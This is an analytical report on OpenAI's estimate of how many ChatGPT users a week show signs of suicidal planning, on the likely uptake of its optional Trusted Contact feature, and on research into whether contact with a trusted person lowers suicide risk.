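Sophie Rottenberg was one of many people who have told ChatGPT about thoughts of suicide. NPR reported in September that more than a million users a week "discuss suicide and self-harm." That figure is a count of ChatGPT's users multiplied by a percentage that OpenAI published in October 2025. The user count has since grown by half, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated the percentage. The percentage also describes a narrower group than NPR's wording suggests.

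### From 0.15 percent to 1.35 million

The percentage comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post mostly about how a new model had improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. OpenAI estimated that around 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

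OpenAI didn't convert either rate into a number of people. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had told developers that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to WeRSM's *ChatGPT hits 800 million weekly active users*. 0.15 percent of that is 1.2 million. NPR did the calculation in August 2026 with 900 million users and got 1.35 million, noting that the result depended on OpenAI's user count being accurate.

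By then the count was almost six months old. OpenAI had announced it in February, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). In July the weekly figure was close to 1 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). At the end of that month OpenAI said it had passed 1 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a figure of 1.2 billion in late September. OpenAI was still citing more than 1.2 billion in early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

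| Date of user count | Weekly users | 0.15 percent of them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | 1.2 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 1.35 million |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | 1.5 million |
| September to December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.8 million |

These user counts are round numbers, so the last column is approximate even if the rate is exactly right. With 1.2 billion users, "more than a million" would hold unless the rate dropped from 0.15 percent to about 0.083 percent.

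### Users and messages

The rate for messages is lower than the rate for users, although it covers a wider range of statements, because a single message is enough for a user to be counted. A man might send ChatGPT 30 messages in a week, 29 about his job and one saying that he intends to end his life. He counts toward the user rate, but only one of his 30 messages counts toward the message rate.

In August 2025, users were sending ChatGPT more than 3 billion messages a day, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). If 0.05 percent of those messages contained some sign of suicidal thoughts or intent, that would be about 1.5 million messages a day. The number of people could be smaller, since one person in crisis may send dozens of messages.

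The message rate also can't be used to work out how many users have suicidal thoughts without a plan. It includes hints and thoughts that the user rate leaves out, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people sent those messages. OpenAI has published no user rate for this broader group, which is probably the one most readers think of when they hear that someone is "suicidal".

### Does the old rate still apply?

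The figure of 1.8 million assumes that the same share of users falls into OpenAI's category now as in October 2025. OpenAI warned then that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behavior changed, and that later measurements might not be directly comparable. The launch post for Trusted Contact in May 2026 and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published a week later, both called serious situations rare but gave no rate.

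ChatGPT's user base has grown, and its makeup has changed. More than half of active adult users now mainly write in a language other than English, and use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Suicide rates and people's willingness to talk about suicide differ between countries. The October post contains no separate estimates by country or language, so there is no way to adjust the old rate for the new mix of users.

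People also use ChatGPT more the longer they have it. Six months after signing up, users in OpenAI's sample were sending 50 percent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Someone who talks to ChatGPT more often has more chances in any week to say something that falls into the category, so the weekly rate could rise even if nobody's mental health had changed. Many newcomers who only want help with a recipe or a cover letter would lower it.

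It is also unclear which accounts OpenAI examined. According to Newsio, the user count OpenAI announced in August 2025 included business and university accounts. OpenAI's later study of adoption covered only adults on individual plans. If OpenAI estimated the 0.15 percent from individual plans alone, multiplying it by all users probably gives too high a number, because people are likely to confide less when using an account their employer provides.

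The old rate is good enough for a rough statement like NPR's. But it would be wrong to report that the number of users who may be planning suicide rose from 1.2 million to 1.8 million in a year, because that increase comes entirely from growth in the user count.

### "Discussing" suicide and planning it

NPR has described the same data in two ways. In August, it referred to people "expressing suicidal plans or intent", which is close to OpenAI's category but omits the word "potential". In September, it referred to users who discuss suicide and self-harm, which is a much broader category.

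OpenAI's category, as the company words it, doesn't include everyone who discusses suicide. It leaves out a student writing an essay on suicide prevention, a widower whose wife died by suicide, and a woman who often thinks about suicide but has no plan and doesn't intend to act. It also leaves out someone who injures herself without wanting to die. OpenAI put its estimate under the heading "Self harm and suicide", which may be why NPR's sentence mentions self-harm, but the company gave no separate rate for self-harm.

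NPR's broader wording in September makes its claim more likely to be true. If more than a million users a week show signs of planning or intent, at least that many discuss suicide or self-harm in some way, and probably far more do. (In a Bipartisan Policy Center survey that NPR cited in August, 3 in 10 adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health.) But the wording makes the figure sound milder than it is, because readers could think it counts people who raise a painful subject, when OpenAI was estimating how many may be planning or intending to die.

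OpenAI based the estimate on what people typed, not on a clinical assessment, and didn't report what happened to them afterwards, so the figure isn't a count of attempts or deaths. It also doesn't show how many different people have such conversations over a year, because someone who has one in March and another in June counts in both weeks.

The October estimate also doesn't show how many people Trusted Contact could help. Some of the people counted aren't eligible for the feature or haven't enrolled, and the feature uses a different threshold from the estimate. A man who describes a plan he made ten years ago might show explicit indicators of planning without being in danger today. Another user might be in serious danger but only hint at it over several conversations. The estimate would probably have missed him because it required explicit indicators. Since May, ChatGPT has been able to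 use short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs, which may help it recognize such a case.

### Why the true number could be higher or lower

Many people hide suicidal thoughts, so the estimate could be too low. Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT, but others presumably keep such thoughts from it, especially if they know software scans their conversations. It is hard to say how common this is. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that people who feel they are a burden on others are drawn to a technology that is free and always available and doesn't judge them. If so, some may be more open with ChatGPT than with a doctor.

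Fiction could distort the estimate in either direction. A novelist may write a suicidal character in the first person, and software may take the words for the novelist's own. A person in danger may also present a real plan as a story, and software may miss it. In August 2026, the research organization Transluce published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes had trouble with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Transluce tested the models' replies, not the method behind the 0.15 percent, but the same ambiguity affects that method.

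Questions asked for research or out of concern for someone else cause a similar problem. A nurse who asks how to tell if a patient has a suicide plan may use many of the same words the patient would.

Classification errors matter more than usual because the category is so rare. OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 of a million users, or 0.1 percent, really are expressing suicidal plans or intent. The software catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else, or about 700 people. That makes about 1,500 flagged users, or 0.15 percent, and nearly half of them don't belong in the category. If the software instead flagged 1,500 users correctly but missed half of the real cases, the true rate would be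 0.3 percent.

With 1.2 billion users, those two cases would mean 1.2 million and 3.6 million people a week. OpenAI wrote that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it didn't say whether it had corrected the 0.15 percent for them. It also didn't give a margin of error or say how many conversations it examined. The only measure of agreement in the post is between clinicians, who agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. That doesn't show how accurately OpenAI sorted the users.

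There is no earlier estimate to check this one against, and OpenAI was new to this kind of measurement. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company did not see how widespread disturbing conversations had become.

The same post contains two other estimates that are easy to confuse with this one. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The attachment estimate is separate from the one behind "more than a million users a week", though both are 0.15 percent. Adding all three estimates would count some people more than once, because a user can show several kinds of risk.

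### Comparison with the general population

About one person in seven worldwide now uses ChatGPT in a given week. Among that many people, a great many will be suicidal even if ChatGPT has no effect on them. OpenAI made a similar point in October 2025, when it wrote that emotional distress exists in every society and that, as ChatGPT's user base grows, some conversations will involve it.

Surveys of the general population give a rough idea of what to expect. The US government estimated from its 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health that in the past year about 5 percent of adults had seriously thought about suicide, about 1.4 percent had made a plan, and 0.6 percent had attempted it.

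The survey's 1.4 percent can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15 percent, because the survey covers a year and OpenAI's estimate covers a week. The figures therefore don't show that ChatGPT users are about a tenth as likely as other people to plan suicide. Assuming a stable set of users, if the same people fell into OpenAI's category every week, the share over a year would still be 0.15 percent. If different people did so every week, and nobody twice, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8 percent. The survey's 1.4 percent lies well inside that range. The two figures would match if the average person in the category had such conversations in between five and six weeks of the year, but OpenAI has published nothing on how often the same people return.

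Even if the time periods matched, the two figures would measure different things. The survey asks American adults directly whether they have made a plan. OpenAI looks for signs of planning or intent in what its users around the world type, and many people with a plan will never mention it to a chatbot. So the comparison suggests only that OpenAI's estimate is not implausibly high or low for such a large population.

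Readers can't tell from the 0.15 percent figure whether ChatGPT makes suicidal thoughts more or less common. The families suing AI companies allege that chatbots led to or supported their relatives' suicides, and Rottenberg's mother believes that having ChatGPT to talk to made her daughter less likely to open up to people. Either kind of harm is compatible with a rate of 0.15 percent, and so is a benefit to other users. Finding out would require asking users and non-users the same questions over a long period, while accounting for the possibility that people already in distress are more likely to turn to ChatGPT.

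## Whether people use a safety feature they must find themselves

In August 2026, OpenAI gave NPR no data on how many people had turned on Trusted Contact or how often they were using it. Spokesperson Gaby Raila said only that the company had seen "good adoption for this optional feature." OpenAI apparently hadn't released a number by early December either, so the best evidence on what share of eligible people turn on such a feature comes from similar tools and schemes elsewhere.

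### What "good adoption" could mean

The words "for this optional feature" matter because few people change optional settings, so adoption could be good by that standard and still be very low. The number of people enrolled could also sound impressive. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had enrolled, that would be 1.2 million people, but 99.9 percent of users would still have no trusted contact.

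Testimony about Instagram shows how a company can make low use of a safety feature sound better than it is. In December 2021 Instagram's owner, Meta, announced Take a Break, which reminds teenagers to pause after scrolling for a while. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote in a blog post that more than 90 percent of teens who set the reminders kept them on. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* explains that this figure counted only teens who had already turned the feature on. At a trial in August 2026, lawyers for four US states produced an internal document showing that at one point only 1.8 percent of teens used it, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed the 1.8 percent figure.

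None of this shows that take-up of Trusted Contact is as low as 1.8 percent. But outsiders can learn very little from "good adoption" unless OpenAI also says how many eligible adults have invited someone and how many of the people invited have accepted.

### Four ways to offer the feature

A company can offer a feature like this in at least four ways:

1. Left in settings: the feature is off, and users have to learn about it and turn it on themselves.
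2. Suggested during distress: the chatbot mentions the feature when a conversation suggests that the user may need it.
3. Asked of everyone at sign-up: each new user has to answer yes or no before continuing, and is free to give either answer.
4. On by default: the feature is on unless the user turns it off.

OpenAI leaves Trusted Contact in the settings and, according to Raila, may also suggest it to people who are typing in distress. When NPR tested a new account, sign-up included no question about the feature.

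OpenAI can't turn Trusted Contact on for everyone, because it doesn't know whom to notify. The user has to name someone, and that person has to agree. Software could perhaps guess from a woman's conversations that she is close to her sister, but the sister might be the person she least wants to tell.

Universities, unlike OpenAI, usually have an emergency contact for each student from registration. HEPI, a British higher education think tank, has published a proposal for an opt-out system, in which a university could contact someone about a student's welfare unless the student had refused. The closest OpenAI could come to this is to show everyone the question with "yes" already selected, but users who left it that way would still have to type in a name.

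### Tools that people have to turn on

Quiet Mode, Instagram's other optional tool for teenagers, silences notifications late at night. Its adoption rate was 8.7 percent, slightly higher than Take a Break's. SBS reported that George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist who worked on these features, testified that the setting was hard to find in the app. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said he hadn't known the numbers but conceded that the company knew adoption would be lower for tools that weren't on by default.

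*Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Volichenko's team had argued for turning Take a Break on automatically for younger teens but didn't get approval. Volichenko told the court that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," meaning Meta's measures of how long and how often people use its products. Meta made the feature the default for teenagers in late 2024, and Mosseri testified that this had made the point about low take-up "entirely moot." The states' lawyer replied that Meta made the change only after the states had sued.

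Parental controls, like Trusted Contact, require a second person to take part. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10 percent of teens on Instagram had enabled parental supervision, according to unnamed sources cited in The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids*, as relayed by Social Media Today.

The share was probably even lower on Snapchat. Evan Spiegel, who runs its parent company, told the US Senate in *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024) that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's through a tool called Family Center. That number equals roughly 0.7 percent of the app's 60 million or so daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide in 2023. Spiegel said in *Testimony of Evan Spiegel* (2024) that more than 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat, so even if every linked account had been American, the share in the US would have been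 at most 2 percent.

Research on parents can suggest higher use. *Parents are worried about their kids' smartphone use* (Greenfield, 2025) reported that less than half of parents fully use parental controls, so a large minority may do so. But that figure covers parental controls in general, whereas the companies' figures each count one tool.

These numbers apply only partly to Trusted Contact. Teenagers may not want a reminder to stop scrolling, and many don't want a parent monitoring them. Adults who name a friend do so for their own benefit, which could raise take-up. But asking a friend to be a trusted contact means talking about suicide, or at least hinting at it, which turning on Quiet Mode doesn't require. Take-up of a few percent would be normal for a safety tool that people have to find themselves.

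### What defaults change

Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues published a 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, according to a summary by Columbia Business School. That means that when people had two options, they chose the preselected one about 27 percent more often.

Most of the studies found that defaults worked, but several found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, pointed out that the studies had an I² of 98 percent, meaning that an estimated 98 percent of the variation between them reflects real differences and not chance. The research gives good reason to think that the way OpenAI offers Trusted Contact affects how many people use it, but the average effect across the studies can't predict by how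 much. The best-known examples, such as organ donation and pension plans, also involve choices that one person can make alone.

Meta reports that 97 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 have stayed within the default restrictions on their accounts. This is weaker support for defaults than it seems, since teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, and many may have stayed because they had to.

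### What happens when someone asks

A required question leaves the decision with the user but makes it harder to put off. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied such a question at a large American financial company. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the retirement savings plan. The company then replaced the form with a telephone line, which employees could call if and when they wanted to enroll. It made the switch for convenience and didn't expect it to affect enrollment, so the change worked as a natural experiment.

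Carroll and colleagues compared 2,231 employees hired in early 1997, who had to return the form, with 2,349 hired in early 1998, who didn't. After three months, 69 percent of the 1997 group had enrolled, against 41 percent of the 1998 group. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The 1998 group took 30 months to reach the enrollment rate the 1997 group had reached in three. Many of the 1998 employees evidently wanted to join but put it off.

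The company made other changes at the same time, such as letting employees borrow from their savings and adding investment options. Carroll and colleagues think these changes made the plan more attractive, in which case the true effect of the form was larger than 28 points. They couldn't separate the effect of requiring an answer from the effect of moving from paper to telephone.

The finding about delay probably applies to Trusted Contact better than the 28 points do, since someone who means to name a friend eventually may have a crisis first. The employees had money to gain, because their employer added at least 50 cents to each dollar they saved, up to a limit. Their form also came with papers they were legally required to return, and the human resources department reminded those who forgot it. Unlike Trusted Contact users, they didn't have to wait for a friend to accept.

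Universities offer evidence much closer to Trusted Contact. Every student at the University of Bristol must name a "Trusted person" when registering, according to the university's *Student's Trusted person*. Each year the university asks for consent to inform that person if it has serious concerns about the student's welfare. Students can refuse, though the university may still contact that person in the most serious situations.

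In the first year of Bristol University's scheme, 94 percent of students agreed to let the university notify an emergency contact, and it contacted the parents of 36 students, according to HuffPost UK's *How Bristol University Is Trying To Prevent Student Suicides*. *Notifying university students' emergency contacts in mental health emergencies* (2023), which used the university's records, found that 91.2 percent of 29,799 students consented in 2020 and 90.4 percent of 31,998 in 2021.

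Like Bristol, Southern Illinois University asks all new students to name a mental health contact or decline to, according to its *Student Optional Disclosure of Private Mental Health Act Policy and Procedures*. Universities UK, which represents British universities, recommends that universities ask students about trusted contacts when they enroll, ask again regularly and get the contact's consent.

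| Tool or scheme | How people came to use it | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Take a Break on Instagram | Teenagers turned it on | 1.8 percent at one point |
| Quiet Mode on Instagram | Teenagers turned it on | 8.7 percent |
| Parental supervision on Instagram | Families turned it on | Under 10 percent |
| Family Center on Snapchat | Parent and teenager linked accounts | About 0.7 percent worldwide |
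| Retirement plan, telephone line | Employees called to enroll | 41 percent after three months |
| Retirement plan, required form | Employees had to answer yes or no | 69 percent after three months |
| Bristol's consent scheme | The university asked at registration | 90 to 94 percent |

The rows differ in many ways besides how people came to use the tool, so the gap between Snapchat's 0.7 percent and Bristol's 90 percent shouldn't be attributed to the question alone. Bristol's students have a relationship with the university, whose staff can get to know them and their circumstances. Most of them name a close relative, as the university recommends, and the scheme doesn't depend on that relative accepting an invitation within a week. ChatGPT users have less reason to trust OpenAI with a friend's phone number. Ninety percent is therefore probably closer to the most Trusted Contact could reach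 than to what it would reach.

### How take-up changes the number of people reached

A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on take-up. It starts from NPR's August estimate of 1,350,000 users a week who may be planning or intending suicide. Suppose that 80 percent of the people they invite as trusted contacts accept, and that automated monitoring and human review together correctly identify 90 percent of cases. Both percentages are invented, and 90 percent may well be too high.

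| Share who invite someone | Users who invite someone | Contact accepts | Case detected, so contact could be notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 13,500 | 10,800 | 9,720 |
| 10 percent | 135,000 | 108,000 | 97,200 |
| 50 percent | 675,000 | 540,000 | 486,000 |

In the first row, 1,336,500 users drop out because they never invite anyone. Another 2,700 drop out because the contact doesn't accept, and 1,080 because OpenAI misses the danger. If every contact accepted and OpenAI missed nothing, the total would rise only from 9,720 to 13,500. Raising the share of users who invite someone from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent would have the same effect.

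Take-up has the most room to grow in the example because it starts at 1 percent, while acceptance and detection are already high and can't exceed 100 percent. If OpenAI detected only 5 percent of cases, better detection would matter far more. Better detection would also help more people as take-up grows, because at 50 percent take-up OpenAI would miss 54,000 enrolled users a week.

The three rates may also affect one another. If OpenAI asked everyone, hundreds of millions of people might get invitations, many from friends who had given it little thought, and a smaller share would probably accept. If acceptance fell from 80 to 40 percent and half of the users at risk invited someone, OpenAI could still notify 243,000 contacts, 25 times as many as in the first row. But 405,000 users at risk would have sent an invitation that nobody accepted, compared with 2,700 in the first row. Asking more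 people could therefore do some harm, because, as Holly Wilcox warned, an unaccepted invitation can itself cause stress.

### Do people at risk enroll as often as others?

The calculation uses the same take-up rate for people at risk as for everyone else. Bristol's records suggest that this is too optimistic, at least when an institution asks everyone. In 2020, the odds of opting in for students with probable clinical depression were 0.63 times those for other students, after adjusting for age, gender and other characteristics. If 91 percent of the other students opted in, about 86 percent of those with probable depression did. Students who declared a disability and those who identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual were also less likely to opt in, and the 2021 records showed the same pattern.

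A five-point difference hardly matters when nearly everyone says yes, but the same odds ratio would matter more for Trusted Contact. If 1 percent of other users invited someone, about 0.63 percent of users at risk would, and the count in the example would fall from 9,720 to about 6,100. If 50 percent of other users did, the count would fall from 486,000 to about 376,000.

In *Barriers to students opting-in to universities notifying emergency contacts*, Linton, Biddle and colleagues (2022) report a May 2019 survey that asked Bristol students whether they had opted in to this and why. Among those who remembered their choice, 53 percent of students with moderate or severe depression had opted in, compared with 64 percent of other students. Of the 320 students who explained why they hadn't opted in, 53 didn't want their contact to worry and 28 preferred to tell the person themselves. Another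 24 hadn't known that they could opt in, even though the university asks at registration. Only one student in ten answered the survey, so the reasons are more useful than the percentages.

People at risk could instead be more likely than other users to enroll in a feature left in settings. Someone who has never had suicidal thoughts has little reason to look for Trusted Contact, while someone who survived a crisis last year may seek it out. ChatGPT also suggests the feature to some people in distress. If 1 percent of all users enrolled but 5 percent of those at risk did, the total in the example would be 48,600 people instead of 9,720. OpenAI could settle this by comparing the enrollment rate among users whose conversations its software flags with the rate among everyone else, but it has published neither figure.

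### The case for asking early

Wilcox told NPR that it would be ideal to offer Trusted Contact to all users "when they are not yet in an emergency." This is consistent with her worry about unaccepted invitations. A user may be somewhat hurt if a friend lets an invitation lapse, but outside an emergency the user is better able to ask why or choose someone else.

Participants in Ursula Whiteside's focus groups wanted to choose a person while they were thinking clearly, which supports the same timing. Many members of her peer support groups occasionally turn to chatbots alongside the people who support them, so they knew the technology they were judging. Whiteside thinks the feature could be especially helpful for people who, like them, already understand how much human connection can help in a crisis. But their views can't show how many other ChatGPT users would agree to choose someone.

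In an economic model by Carroll and colleagues, requiring people to choose works best when they tend to procrastinate and the best choice differs greatly from person to person. A default works best when people know too little to choose well. Trusted Contact fits the first case fairly well, because a user is likely to know better than OpenAI which friend would respond kindly, or whether any would.

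Unlike a question at sign-up, a suggestion during distress reaches people when the subject is relevant to them, but the contact may not accept in time. OpenAI could use both. It would also have to ask existing users at some point, because a question at sign-up would miss them.

### Objections to asking everyone

Many people will dismiss the question without reading it, as they do with cookie notices. The retirement study suggests that requiring an answer can help, since only about 5 percent of employees failed to return the form, but ChatGPT has no human resources department to follow up with people who don't respond. An app can refuse to continue until the user answers, but the user may not give the answer much thought. In the Bristol survey, 54 percent of students weren't sure what they had chosen about six months earlier. Users who said yes to Trusted Contact would also have to name someone,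 and would probably hear from that person about the invitation, so fewer people would enroll without noticing.

A person in a hurry may also name the wrong contact. Carroll and colleagues found no evidence that a deadline made employees careless. Those who had to choose a savings rate within a month chose, if anything, less erratically than those who took their time. But a poor savings rate is easy to correct later. If someone names a partner at sign-up and forgets about it, ChatGPT could notify that partner two years later, after the relationship has turned abusive. The user can remove a contact at any time and gets a warning from ChatGPT before any human review, but a person in crisis can't rely on either protection. Asking again every year, as Bristol does, would be a better safeguard.

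Some users will find the question alarming. A person who downloaded ChatGPT to plan a vacation may wonder why it wants an emergency contact. OpenAI could word the question gently, such as by asking whether there is someone it should contact if it is seriously worried about the user, much as a doctor's office asks every patient. But gentle wording can only help so much, because users can't give meaningful consent unless they know that the feature is about suicide, that software looks for signs of danger in their conversations and that staff may read some of them.

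That information could drive some people away or make them more guarded. Among the Bristol students who explained why they hadn't opted in, 12 mentioned privacy and 11 thought this wasn't the university's role. Those students declined and stayed, but leaving a university is much harder than switching chatbots. Someone who switched to one with weaker safeguards could end up worse off than if OpenAI had never asked. Making it easy to decline would reduce this risk, especially if OpenAI made clear that declining wouldn't affect the rest of the service.

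Losing users would also cost OpenAI money, and Volichenko's testimony shows that Meta weighed such costs when it decided how to offer a safety tool. Trusted Contact should reduce revenue less than Take a Break, because it doesn't encourage people to cut back on the product. The loss would come mainly from people who abandon the sign-up or distrust the question. OpenAI could measure it by asking only a random portion of new users and comparing how many in each group still use ChatGPT a month later.

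## Whether contact with a trusted person prevents suicide

Getting more people to enroll would do little good if a call from a friend doesn't help. In its launch post, OpenAI justified Trusted Contact by citing expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. That may well be right, but the feature depends on three separate claims:

1. People with close ties to others die by suicide less often.
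2. Adding contact to the life of someone at risk lowers that risk.
3. A notification from a company leads to the kind of contact that helps.

Each claim could be true even if the next is false. For example, if people with good mental health find it easier to keep friends, connected people would die by suicide less often, but giving a lonely person one more contact might not lower their risk.

### People who live alone

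It is hard to measure how connected someone is, so many studies use whether a person lives alone, a cruder measure that official registers record. *Assessment of the relationship between living alone and suicidal behaviors* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pooled nine studies that followed 3.7 million people in total, for 11 years on average. The figures below are adjusted for other differences between people who lived alone and people who didn't.

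| Outcome | Studies | Hazard ratio for living alone | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 8 | 1.27 | 1.06 to 1.48 |
| Death by suicide, men | 5 | 1.26 | 1.15 to 1.37 |
| Death by suicide, women | 5 | 1.07 | 0.93 to 1.20 |
| Suicide attempt | 3 | 1.45 | 1.13 to 1.77 |

A hazard ratio of 1.27 means people living alone died by suicide at a 27 percent higher rate than people living with others. If the rate among people living with others were 15 per 100,000 a year, it would be about 19 per 100,000 among those living alone. The association was clear only in men, and the results for women are compatible with no difference.

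This association is modest. In a population where a third of people live alone, it would account for about 8 percent of suicides even if living alone caused all of the increase in risk, which it probably doesn't. Before adjustment, the hazard ratio was 2.07 in the five studies that reported one. The two figures come from different sets of studies, but such a large drop after adjustment suggests that much of the raw difference is due to who ends up living alone. Depression can end a marriage, for instance, and adjustment may not have removed all such effects.

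Living alone is also a poor measure of whether someone has contact with a trusted person, which is what Trusted Contact is supposed to provide. Some people who live alone have many close friends, and some who live with their families tell them nothing. Sophie Rottenberg had moved in with her parents a few months before she died.

### Feeling like a burden

According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, people come to want to die when they feel both that they don't belong and that they are a burden on others, and have no hope that either will change. They make a serious attempt only if they have also become capable of one, for example by losing some of their fear of death.

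*The interpersonal theory of suicide* (Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues, 2017) pooled results from 122 samples and found support for the theory. Feeling both disconnected and like a burden was associated with suicidal thoughts. But the combined effects were modest, and other combinations of the same factors predicted risk about as well as the one the theory proposes.

Feeling like a burden seems to matter more than not belonging. In *Suicidal ideation and suicide attempts among university students in South Korea*, the correlation with suicidal ideation was about 0.6 for feeling like a burden and 0.36 for not belonging. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) *Perceived burdensomeness and suicidal ideation* (Li, Ju and Guo, 2026), which surveyed 2,167 Chinese students, found a lower correlation for feeling like a burden, 0.40. In *Childhood trauma and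 suicidal behavior risk*, which examined both feelings together, only feeling like a burden was independently associated with the risk of suicidal behavior.

The findings in adolescents are less consistent. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*, a systematic review, describes some studies in which the two feelings together went with the most severe suicidal thoughts, and others in which only feeling like a burden mattered. Much of this research also can't establish cause and effect. The Chinese survey collected all its answers at one time, and being suicidal may make a person feel like a burden.

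If the theory is roughly right, a call from a friend could help or harm. Someone who believes that others would be better off without her may doubt it when a friend phones at midnight and is plainly glad to reach her. Or she may conclude that keeping her friend awake makes her even more of a burden. The effect would depend largely on how the friend sounds, so OpenAI has good reason to advise contacts against making the person feel guilty.

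The choice of trusted person matters too. *Mapping interpersonal-to-cognitive pathways with suicidal ideation* argues that contact in itself may matter less than whether a relationship makes a person feel accepted and valued, which critical or hostile relationships don't do. Under this theory, there is no reason to expect contact from a husband to help if he reacts to the notification with anger.

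### When clinicians add contact

The best evidence that added contact can lower risk comes from programs for people whom hospitals already know to be suicidal. Many of these programs use safety planning, in which a patient and a clinician write a short personal plan for the next crisis. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons* lists its usual six parts:

1. Recognizing the warning signs of a crisis.
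2. Coping strategies the person can use alone.
3. People who can provide distraction.
4. Family or friends the person can ask for help with the crisis.
5. Mental health services to contact.
6. Limiting access to means of suicide.

Trusted Contact corresponds most closely to the fourth part, although in a safety plan it is the patient who contacts the friend.

Ivan Miller, a psychologist at Brown University and Butler Hospital, led a study of nearly 1,400 suicidal patients in the emergency departments of eight hospitals. The study tested a program of specialized screening, guidance on safety planning and periodic phone calls afterwards. Patients in the program had a 20 percent lower relative risk of attempting suicide than those who got standard care, and made 30 percent fewer attempts in total, according to Brown University (2017).

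The two percentages differ because one person can make several attempts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 patients would make 30 attempts under standard care, and 16 would make 21 with the program. Four fewer people in 100 would attempt suicide, a worthwhile benefit, but 16 would still do so.

Brown University called the study a clinical trial, but *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) classes it as nonrandomized, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the care they received. The study also can't separate the effects of the screening, the plan and the calls, or isolate the effect of listing friends' names on the plan.

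Other studies of adults also combine several kinds of help. In 2018, the psychologist Barbara Stanley and colleagues compared safety planning plus follow-up calls with usual care in emergency departments, and found less suicidal behavior among patients who got the plan and the calls. That study was large but not randomized either. A 2021 meta-analysis of adults drew on these two studies and two randomized trials with people who had attempted suicide. One trial, in Taiwan, combined crisis postcards with case management, and the other tested a brief therapy. The meta-analysis found that such programs reduced suicidal behavior but not suicidal thoughts.

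Among children and adolescents, Albaum and colleagues found no clear benefit. In the three studies that measured suicide attempts, the risk ratio was 1.03, or almost no difference, but the confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 8.88, which is compatible with anything from an 88 percent reduction to nearly nine times the risk. Several of the studies were small pilots. Trusted Contact is for adults, so the more favorable adult evidence is the better guide, but the adolescent results are a reason not to assume that a plan will work just because it has names on it.

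Repeated contact may be important. One study in the review involved 142 hospitalized adolescents who all made a safety plan. About half then got six follow-up calls, and the rest got one. Albaum and colleagues thought the additional calls might be linked to better outcomes, though the study wasn't fully randomized. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a narrative review, likewise found that safety planning seemed to work better with follow-up calls, supportive messages or coordinated care than on its own.

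### Supporters whom the patient chooses

The program most like Trusted Contact is the Youth-Nominated Support Team, which the psychologist Cheryl King and colleagues developed for adolescents in psychiatric hospitals. Each teenager names several caring adults, and staff teach those adults about the teenager's difficulties and treatment. The adults then keep in touch with the teenager for about three months, and staff phone the adults regularly during that time.

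In a randomized trial, King and colleagues did not find that the program reduced suicide attempts overall. But when they checked death records more than a decade later, fewer of the adolescents assigned to it had died from any cause. This is encouraging because few programs have been followed for so long, but there were few deaths and the trial wasn't designed to measure mortality.

The psychiatrist Jerome Motto ran a well-known trial of a much lighter form of contact, in which researchers sent short letters of concern to former psychiatric patients who had turned down further treatment. In the first two years, fewer of them died by suicide than in a group that got no letters. Later trials of postcards and text messages have had mixed results. Unlike Motto's letters, which went repeatedly to the patients themselves whether or not anyone had noticed a crisis, a Trusted Contact notification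 goes to a friend after OpenAI has detected a crisis.

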